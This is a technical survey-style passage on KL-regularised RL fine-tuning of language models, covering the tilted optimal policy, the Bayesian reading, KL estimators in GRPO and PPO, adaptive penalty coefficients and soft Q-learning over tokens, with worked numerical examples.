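This fits the policy to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It works because the formula for the optimal policy can also be solved for the reward. Any policy that gives positive probability to the same texts as the reference is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

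### When the reward is 0 or 1

A program that checks answers usually gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy succeeds on a given prompt, and $s$ the probability that $\pi^*$ does. The general rule for log-odds then becomes

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta},$$

and the KL divergence from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=s\log\frac{s}{p}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p}.$$

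All successful texts have the same reward, so $\pi^*$ keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy, and the same is true of the failures. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the total probability of the failures goes to zero and $\pi^*$ approaches the reference policy conditioned on success. Sampling from the reference and discarding every failure gives the same distribution as this limit. If Ay and By count as successes in the four-text example and the other two as failures, the limit gives Ay a probability of 0.75 and By 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as in the reference. The limiting policy's KL divergence from the reference is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference policy's probability of success. Here it is $\log 2.5=0.92$ nats.

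When $\beta$ is exactly zero, the objective doesn't single out this policy, because always writing Ay, always writing By and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum reward of 1. Dymetman describes the penalty as a tie-breaker. Among policies that always succeed, the conditioned reference has the smallest KL divergence, so even a tiny $\beta$ favours it. Always writing By has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats.

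The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how often the reference already solves the prompt. At $\beta=0.1$, a success rate of 1% rises to 99.6%, one in 10,000 rises to 69%, and one in a million rises to only 2%. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% success requires $\beta=0.23$ if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and $\beta=0.45$ if it succeeds half the time. He suggests that developers choose a target success rate and derive $\beta$ from it, although they would first have to estimate the reference's success rate, $p$.

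Training directly towards the conditioned reference, without $\beta$, does not work with the usual direction of KL. The target gives failures a probability of zero, while any language model gives them some probability, so the divergence is infinite, even for $\pi^*$ at every positive $\beta$. In the opposite direction, the divergence between the target and $\pi^*$ is finite and shrinks to zero as $\beta$ falls.

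### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The formula for $\pi^*$ looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this resemblance explains why the method works.

They first consider the objective without a KL penalty. If one text has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward produces only that text. Better exploration wouldn't prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the optimum. A better reward wouldn't help either. They write that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we still would not want a model that could say only one thing. They concede that for tasks like translation a user may want only the best output, but they see value in the full distribution there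 too, because it shows how uncertain the model is.

With the penalty, the reference policy becomes the prior over texts. The evidence is that the text is "optimal", which is true of a text $y$ with probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. (Rewards must be zero or less, since a probability can't exceed one.) Conditioning the prior on this evidence gives the posterior, $\pi^*$. Computing a posterior exactly is often impossible, and a standard substitute is variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. KL-regularised training does the same kind of search, since maximising $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ minimises the KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

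If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta=1$, then $\pi^*$ is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For example, if two texts are equally likely under the reference policy, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive, then the first is three times as likely as the second under $\pi^*$.

The practical advantage that Korbak and colleagues claim is that modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, is separated from inference, which means finding a way to sample from it. For example, a natural target for a chatbot that must never swear is the reference policy conditioned on the text containing no swear words, and one can choose that target before deciding how to reach it. Training is one way to reach a target. Another is rejection sampling, which draws a text from the reference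 policy, accepts it with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. The accepted texts follow $\pi^*$ exactly, without any training. In the four-text example, this accepts 29% of draws at $\beta=1$ and 11% at $\beta=0.25$. When a model behaves badly, the separation lets developers check whether they chose the wrong target or training failed to reach it.

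### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reinforcement learning without a KL term degrades the models. Generative distributional control, which minimises the forward KL from a chosen target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as KL-regularised training. They call this a double dissociation and infer that KL-regularised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

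The identity that supports the Bayesian reading also weakens this inference. For any positive $\beta$, maximising $J$ and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ are the same problem, with the same optimum and, up to a factor of $\beta$, the same gradients. No experiment on KL-regularised training could therefore show that one description accounts for its success and the other doesn't. The argument has to rely on comparisons with other objectives, and preferences are present in those comparisons too. Distributional control builds them into its target, and without them, minimising the divergence from the reference returns the reference. The comparisons support only the narrower claim that training needs a target distribution that covers more than a single text.

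Training on reward alone doesn't have to end in collapse either. With 0/1 rewards, the conditioned reference is among the policies that maximise expected reward, though nothing steers training towards it. Stopping early also has much the same effect as a penalty, at least in an idealised setting. Tan and Hong consider a policy that can represent any distribution and that follows an exact form of gradient ascent, the natural gradient, in infinitely small steps. After training for a time $t$, it has become

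$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}\,r(y)\right).$$

If $\beta$ goes to zero in this formula, the exponent becomes $t\,r(y)$. Unpenalised training that stops at $t=4$ would produce the same policy as fully converged training with $\beta=0.25$. Real PPO training is far from this ideal, but the result shows that reward maximisation can pass through the same posteriors before the policy collapses.

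The deeper disagreement is over whether collapse is a fault. A person who asks for the best move in a chess position gains nothing from a policy that sometimes plays the third best. The same goes for a model that uses tools or takes actions over many steps. If users want ten different drafts, a reward that values each draft less the more it resembles the others would encourage variety directly. Keeping the policy close to web text is a roundabout way to do this.

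Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), gives the main argument on the other side. Nobody can be certain of having the right reward, and a policy optimised hard against a wrong one may score well in ways its designers never imagined. Human text carries a lot of information about what people want, so Korbak treats closeness to it as a safety constraint. The argument is a good reason to keep a penalty while the reward is doubtful, but it doesn't show that a spread of answers is valuable in itself. It would also weaken as rewards became more reliable, and a program that checks a proof is already more reliable than a model of what labellers like.

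### What counts as evidence, and how strongly

The posterior has a meaning beyond the formula only if $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability of some event. The log-probability reward above satisfies this, and so does a 0/1 reward in the limit of small $\beta$, where the event is success. Rewards learned from comparisons fit less well. Under the choice model that Ziegler and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both use, labellers prefer a text with reward $r$ to a fixed rival with reward $r_0$ with probability $\sigma(r-r_0)$. This probability levels off near one once the text is clearly better, but $e^{r/\beta}$ keeps growing, so a text that labellers would already choose 99% of the time still gains weight as its score rises. Subtracting the highest reward makes $e^{r/\beta}$ at most one, as the derivation requires, but doesn't make it the probability of an actual event.

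Bayes' rule has no equivalent of $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues set $\beta$ to one in their derivation, noting that any other value can be absorbed into the reward. The algebra allows this, but it changes the meaning. If the reward is a log probability, dividing it by $\beta=0.1$ raises the probability to the tenth power. The three-to-one ratio between the two texts' chances of being inoffensive would become 59,049 to one, as if ten independent classifiers had each given the same ratio. Small values of $\beta$ are common in practice, so a trained policy may correspond to an update on far more evidence than anyone collected.

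As noted above, every policy that gives nonzero probability to exactly the same texts as the reference is optimal for some reward. Every such policy, even a badly collapsed one, is therefore also a "posterior" for some evidence. The Bayesian description is informative only when the evidence has a meaning independent of the policy it is supposed to explain.

Korbak and colleagues state two limits themselves. Their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. Nor does it explain a regularity that Bai and colleagues had reported in 2022, that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Part of that regularity does follow from the tilted distribution, however. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. For a slight tilt, the mean reward rises by about $\sigma_r^2/\beta$ while the KL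 divergence is about $\sigma_r^2/2\beta^2$, so

$$\text{gain in reward}\approx\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The relation is exact for every $\beta$ if rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution. In the four-text example at $\beta=1$, it predicts a gain of 0.52, and the true gain is 0.56. The relation explains the pattern in real training only to the extent that the policy stays close to the tilted family as it trains.

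### Uncertainty that the posterior leaves out

The posterior $\pi^*(y)$ is not the probability that $y$ is the best text, though its name suggests that. The text By is certainly the best of the four, yet at $\beta=1$ its probability is 0.343. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make this objection to the whole tradition of deriving reinforcement learning from exponentiated rewards, including the 2018 tutorial by Levine on which Korbak and colleagues draw. They argue that such methods leave out the agent's uncertainty about the rewards, and so the value of learning what they are.

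O'Donoghue and colleagues give the example of a choice among many actions. One action gives a reward of 1, a second gives either 2 or −2, and all the others give slightly less than 1. An agent with many rounds ahead should try the unknown action once. Half the time, it finds a reward of 2 that it can collect in every later round. Otherwise, it gets 3 less than the best known action for one round. But a policy that weights actions by $e^{r/\beta}$ uses the expected reward, which is 0 for the unknown action. With 100 actions and $\beta=1$, it tries that action about once in 270 rounds, and with $\beta=0.25$ about once in 5,400. O'Donoghue and colleagues repair the method by adding a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried. On a grid where the only reward lies at the end of one exact sequence of moves, the repaired version kept working as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning did not.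 *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) is more critical, calling the standard approach's posteriors invalid and arbitrarily poor.

Only part of this carries over to text. A fixed reward model will score any completion on request, so the agent isn't discovering rewards in the way the example assumes, and O'Donoghue and colleagues say that these algorithms can do extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. Two problems remain. A reward model normally returns a single score, so $\pi^*$ treats a score of 2 the same whether it is a wild guess or well supported. Exploration also becomes the bottleneck when success is rare. For a prompt that the reference solves once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.05$ succeeds 99.8% of the time, but a training run that starts from the reference would need about a million samples of that prompt to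 see its first success.

### Does training reach the optimum?

In his thesis, Korbak separates two claims. The first is that RLHF amounts to conditioning "in the limit", which the algebra proves. The second, known as the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that the policies training actually produces behave like conditioned versions of the reference. The proof doesn't settle this second claim because it is empirical.

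In 2019, Ziegler et al. found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so they began adjusting $\beta$ to hit a target divergence. For a given reward and $\beta$, $\pi^*$ has only one KL divergence from the reference, so if the runs shared a reward, they can't all have reached $\pi^*$.

Dymetman shows how training can miss the target in a case small enough to compute exactly. Each text consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it succeeds if its last token matches its first. The reference succeeds about 35% of the time. He restricted the policy so that its third token could depend only on the second, not on the first token it has to match. At $\beta=0.2$, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three texts that repeat a single token throughout. At $\beta=0.05$, it put more than 99% on one of them.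 The reference conditioned on success gives about half of its probability to the other six successful texts, which the trained policies almost never produce.

Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the restriction, but the restriction can't account for all of it. A restricted policy could vary its first token and then repeat that token. This policy would always succeed, and it would score a higher $J$ than one that writes a single fixed text because its KL divergence is lower. Gradient ascent failed to find it. When he lifted the restriction so that the policy could represent the target exactly, training at small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a larger $\beta$ substantially reduced the problem, so the path training takes can matter as much as the optimum.

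## How is the penalty computed, and what goes wrong?

The KL penalty in $J$ is an average over every text that the policy could write, so no program can compute it exactly. Training programs estimate it from the texts they have already sampled for scoring. For each text, the program runs both models over it and adds up the log ratios of the probabilities they give to its tokens, which takes little compute. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and can even be negative.

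Rao–Blackwellisation reduces the noise by replacing a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is practical to compute. For text, this is practical one position at a time. A program can sample a text and then, at each prefix, sum over the whole vocabulary to get the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. This takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put the vocabularies of current models at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so an answer of 1,000 tokens involves roughly 200 million probabilities per model, or 400 megabytes at two bytes each. Many training programs therefore keep only the probability of the token that the policy chose.

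### Three estimates from one token

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three ways to estimate the KL from that one probability. Write $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled token. Then

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u.$$

The average of $k_1$ over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition. $k_2$ is never negative, and its average is close to the KL when the two models are similar. $k_3$ is $k_1$ plus a control variate, $u-1$, which averages to zero because $\sum\pi\cdot(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)=\sum\pi_{\text{ref}}=1$. This term tends to be low when $k_1$ is high, so it cancels much of the noise. $k_3$ is also never negative, because $\log u$ never exceeds $u-1$.

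Take a single token with two options, A and B:

| | A | B | Average under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| π_ref | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

$k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the true KL, but the values of $k_3$ lie eleven times closer to it. $k_2$ overstates the KL by 12%. Schulman compared the three on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the KL, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. With a true KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for $k_1$ and 1.7 for $k_3$, and $k_2$ overstated the KL by 25%. He concluded that $k_3$ seemed strictly better than $k_2$.

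The advantage of $k_3$ over $k_1$ can reverse, though. Suppose the reference gives A and B probability 0.5 each, while the policy gives A 0.999 and B 0.001. The true KL is 0.685. When the policy samples B, $u$ is 500 and $k_3$ is 493, so most of the average of $k_3$ comes from an event that happens about once in a thousand samples. The standard deviation is about 16 for $k_3$ and 0.2 for $k_1$.

### In the reward or in the loss

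The penalty can be placed in the reward or in the loss, and the two placements produce different gradients. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted $\beta k_1$ from the reward. The penalty was then a fixed number, and the policy gradient made texts with a lower total reward less likely. GRPO instead adds $\beta k_3$ at every token to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Software then differentiates the formula for $k_3$ with respect to the model's parameters, treating the sampled texts as fixed.

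The average of an estimate $k$ depends on the parameters in two ways: they determine which texts the policy samples, and they determine the value of $k$ on each text. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. Tang and Munos worked out what the first term amounts to for each estimate, treating the output as a single choice.

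For $k_1$ it is nothing at all. The reference doesn't depend on the parameters, so $\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi]=\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

With $k_1$ in the loss, the logged KL value looks sensible at every step, but the penalty only adds noise to the gradient and does not pull the policy towards the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. $k_1$ belongs in the reward because the first term in the same calculation is zero, which leaves the second as the whole gradient.

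For $k_2$, the derivative is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is what $k_1$ contributes from the reward. So $k_2$ has the wrong value but the right gradient.

For $k_3$, the derivative is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 averages out as before, which leaves

$$-\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

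This is the gradient of the forward KL, and it comes entirely from the control variate, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos multiply that term by a factor $\lambda$, which leaves the average of the estimate unchanged, and find that the strength of the regularisation is proportional to $\lambda$. They call the effect incidental and treat the practice as a bug.

In the two-option example, let one parameter, the log-odds of A, control the policy. The expected gradients are then:

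| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.275 (correct) | 0 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 (correct) |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

Using $k_3$ in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the forward KL, and the result can have the wrong sign. Suppose the policy assigns token A probability 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the reference assigns each 0.5. $k_1$ penalises A by 0.59 and gives B a bonus of 1.61, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. $k_3$ can't be negative, so it penalises both tokens, A by 0.14 and B by 2.39. B, whose probability is already too low, receives the larger penalty, so training pushes the policy further from the reference.

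### What the forward penalty asks for

A forward penalty on a single choice has a different optimum. In place of the exponential tilt, Tang and Munos give

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ (unrelated to the factor above) is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four texts used earlier, with rewards 0, 1, 0 and 2, the two optima compare as follows:

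| | Ax | Ay | Bx | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.139 | 0.379 | 0.139 | 0.343 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.136 | 0.480 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.946 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.25 | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.853 |

Under the forward penalty, a poor text loses probability roughly in proportion to $\beta$, whereas under the reverse penalty it loses probability exponentially. Some researchers choose the forward penalty for this reason, but a developer who uses $k_3$ in the loss gets the forward penalty without intending to.

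For text, even this optimum is only a guide, because GRPO applies the forward penalty to each token separately, along prefixes sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos note that this combination isn't the gradient of any sequence-level divergence.

A second error arises from working token by token, and it affects losses with the right direction of KL too. The gradient of the sequence KL is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid s_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid s_s)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

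so the weight on each token includes the log ratios of all the tokens after it. A token-level loss keeps only the term $s=t$. Recall the two-token texts in which the policy starts with "a" 90% of the time and the reference does so half the time, and the models differ by 1 nat after "b" but agree after "a". A token-level loss pulls the first choice towards 0.5 with a gradient of 0.198 on its log-odds. But choosing "b" more often leads to more disagreement later, and with that included the gradient is only 0.108. If the later disagreement stays as it is, the sequence KL is lowest when the policy chooses "a" 73% of the time.

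### What happens in real training

Using the wrong direction of the KL divergence may hardly matter when the policy stays close to the reference, because the two directions are nearly equal there. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. At $\beta=0.001$, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient produced about the same reward for the same KL. Using $k_1$ in the loss moved the policy furthest from the reference for the reward it gained.

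The estimates behaved differently when the models started far apart. In a second experiment, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL on the smaller model's own samples. Putting $k_3$ in the loss did little to reduce the KL. A loss with the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster.

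Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. For each problem, they sampled five answers of at most 1,024 tokens each from the current policy. The baseline for each answer was the average reward of the other four.

| Configuration | Expected gradient | Training |
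|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | correct minus forward | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the Llama runs were unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. The Qwen runs were less sensitive to the noise, though they too became unstable at $\beta=1$. The stable Qwen runs performed like training without a penalty, as expected from the algebra. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$.

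Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, on MATH-style problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. $k_1$ in the reward gave better results throughout. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, its average relative gain was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on the science questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. They also used each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. With Qwen at $\beta=0.1$, both versions also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

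These gains may overstate the effect of a correct gradient. The comparison holds $\beta$ fixed, but the same $\beta$ can restrain the policy by different amounts in the two configurations. Shah and colleagues found that a higher $\beta$ lowered performance in both, and that the forward KL from the reference stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss. A stronger penalty could therefore explain part of that configuration's lower performance. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL and saw almost no difference, although only during training and with the policy near the reference. Shah and colleagues say their KL and entropy measurements don't explain the gap.

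### When the samples are out of date

Everything so far assumes that the texts come from the current policy. But PPO and GRPO reuse each batch for several steps, so they correct the reward term with the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO leaves this ratio out of its KL term, so they replace $k_3$ with $\rho\,k_3$.

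This small change fixes two problems together. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\,\big(k_3+1-u\big)\nabla\log\pi=\rho\,k_1\nabla\log\pi.$$

The terms in $u$ cancel, leaving the correct token-level gradient of the reverse KL, reweighted for the old samples. The correction works even on fresh samples, where $\rho$ equals 1 but its derivative isn't zero. It still omits each token's effect on later tokens. Zhang and colleagues report scores up to 6 percentage points higher than those of DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, on two sets of olympiad-qualifier problems. Their method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the KL correction.

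DeepSeek, which developed GRPO, has since adopted the same correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that plain $k_3$ puts unbounded weight on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noise degrades the samples and destabilises training. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, one appearance of the rare token has a weight of 499 under plain $k_3$ and 6.2 after the correction.

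The problem is worse when a method computes $u$ for a whole text, because the ratios of the individual tokens multiply. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports such a case for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions in parallel. With $k_3$, rare but extreme gradient spikes made training fail, and training was stable only with $k_2$. Shah and colleagues saw no such failures with $k_3$ in the loss, but they applied it token by token, to short answers.

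Shah and colleagues also tested samples that were far out of date. Large training systems often run asynchronously, with some machines generating texts while others update the model, so the texts come from older versions of the model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with $\beta=0.005$ and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty. Putting $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised it, but the other two configurations did not. None of the four has the correct sequence gradient on old samples, so the two that stabilised training did so with an inexact gradient.

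### Two later objections

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that token-level losses omit later KL penalties, but they found that moving the penalty into GRPO's reward made training collapse in all three Qwen3 models they tried, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They attribute the collapse to GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a problem all fail, with log ratios of 1, 2, 3 and 4 nats, and $\beta$ is 0.001. The penalties differ by at most 0.003, but they are the only differences in reward within the group. Dividing by their standard deviation turns them into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. The size of $\beta$ therefore has no effect in such a group. Shah and colleagues avoided this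 problem because their training methods don't divide by the standard deviation.

Yao and colleagues compute the advantage from the original reward, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of the log ratios from the current token to the end. They scored models by the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of olympiad-qualifier problems, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 63.9% with this full-gradient method, 51.3% with the penalty in the loss and 53.1% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the penalty in the loss, reaching 46.5% compared with 41.1% for the full-gradient method. The full-gradient method therefore has no consistent advantage in their results.

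Zhang and Ba reject the sequence-level gradient for long reasoning. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the weight on the first token includes 10,000 log ratios, most of which have little to do with that token. They argue that when answers are long and rewards are reliable, the KL should stay in the loss, token by token, even though the sequence-level version matches the objective. As evidence, they cite results on seven sets of questions that require a search engine, where WARP, an existing method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% and GRPO averaged 31.2%. But the two methods differ in more than the penalty, and those other differences could account for much of the gap.

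They don't defend plain $k_3$ either, and derive a corrected version similar to that of Zhang and colleagues. They also derive a method between sampled and exact KL, which computes the exact terms for the $k$ most likely tokens (32 in most of their experiments) and samples one token to represent the rest. Combined with a reference that slowly follows the policy, this method raised the average from 34.8% with plain $k_3$ to 36.4% with the reverse KL and 42.3% with the forward KL.

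### Setting β

The simplest approach is to keep $\beta$ fixed throughout training. GRPO's normalisation complicates this. For 0/1 rewards, Yao and colleagues show that it multiplies the reward gradient for a prompt with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged. Relative to the reward, the penalty's effective coefficient is therefore $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is $0.5\beta$ for a problem the policy solves half the time and about $0.1\beta$ for one it solves 1% of the time. As an unintended result, the policy can move further from the reference on hard problems.

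The alternative is to choose a KL and let $\beta$ adjust. Ziegler and colleagues did this in their style experiments with a simple controller. After measuring the current KL, it computes a relative error, limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and changes $\beta$ in proportion:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

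With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips it to 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%. At 6.3 nats, the error is 0.05 and $\beta$ rises by 0.5%. Clipping prevents one noisy measurement from changing the penalty abruptly, but $\beta$ can still double in 35 updates if the error persists and each update adds 2%. The style-task runs in Ziegler et al. had about 1,950 batches, so $\beta$ had enough time to settle.

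Someone still has to choose the target, and the controller can work only if the penalty has a nonzero expected gradient. With $k_1$ in the loss, if the KL were above the target, the controller would keep raising $\beta$, and each increase would add noise without pulling the policy back.

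## How does the same objective become soft Q-learning over tokens?

The tilted distribution $\pi^*$ gives the best probability for every whole text. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that optimising over distributions of whole texts is equivalent to optimising over token-by-token policies. But the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't show how much a single token is worth when the reward arrives hundreds of tokens later. Soft Q-learning uses two equations to assign a value to every prefix and every possible next token.

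### Working backwards from the last token

Suppose the policy is in state $s$ and has only one token left to choose. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for choosing token $a$. The policy should maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

This is the sequence-level problem again, with tokens in place of texts, so it has the same solution. The best next-token distribution is a tilted one, and the best achievable score, which was $\beta\log Z$ for a prompt, now belongs to the state:

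$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

$V(s)$ is the soft value of the state. Now go back one token. Choosing $a$ earns an immediate reward $r(s,a)$, which is usually zero before the end of the text, and leads to a longer text $s'$, from which the best achievable score is $V(s')$. So

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),$$

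with $V=0$ once the text is finished. Repeating these steps back to the prompt gives the optimal policy at every prefix. Each state can have its own solution because an unrestricted policy can change its probabilities after one prefix without affecting any other. The soft Q-value leaves out the KL charge for token $a$ itself but includes the charges for all later tokens, through $V(s')$.

The four texts from earlier show the calculation. The reference starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A it writes x or y with equal probability, and after B it writes x three times out of four. The rewards are 0 for Ax and Bx, 1 for Ay and 2 for By. At $\beta=1$,

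$$V(\text{A})=\log(0.5+0.5e)=0.620,\qquad V(\text{B})=\log(0.75+0.25e^2)=0.954.$$

At the prompt, $V=\log(0.6e^{0.620}+0.4e^{0.954})=0.768$, which equals $\log Z$. The optimal probability of starting with B is therefore $0.4\,e^{0.954-0.768}=0.482$. After B, the optimal probability of y is $0.25\,e^{2-0.954}=0.711$. The product of the two, 0.343, is the probability of By under the tilted distribution, and the probabilities of the other three texts also match.

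Ordinary Q-learning replaces the soft value with a maximum, $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$. It would give A a value of 1 and B a value of 2, and its policy would always write By. The maximum doesn't depend on the reference, so a token with a reference probability of one in a billion counts as much as a common one if a high reward follows it.

### Between the average and the best

Writing the two equations in exponentials makes them linear:

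$$e^{V(s)/\beta}=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\,e^{V(s')/\beta}.$$

This is Todorov's equation from 2006, with rewards in place of costs. Substituting it into itself until the text ends leaves a single average over the reference's own completions of $s$:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R(y)/\beta}\mid s\right],$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward still to come, which is the final score if the reward arrives only at the end. The trained policy doesn't appear in this formula. Its soft values are therefore a fixed target, whereas the value that PPO estimates changes whenever the policy does. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, exploit this by learning how rewards are distributed when the reference completes each prefix. That distribution doesn't depend on $\beta$, so one trained network can supply soft values for any setting of the penalty.

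In the example, the average reward after A is 0.5, and so is the average reward after B. The soft values differ anyway:

| β | V(A) | V(B) | Probability of starting with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit as β grows | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.539 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.954 | 0.482 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 1.334 | 0.696 |
| 0.25 | 0.831 | 1.654 | 0.947 |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

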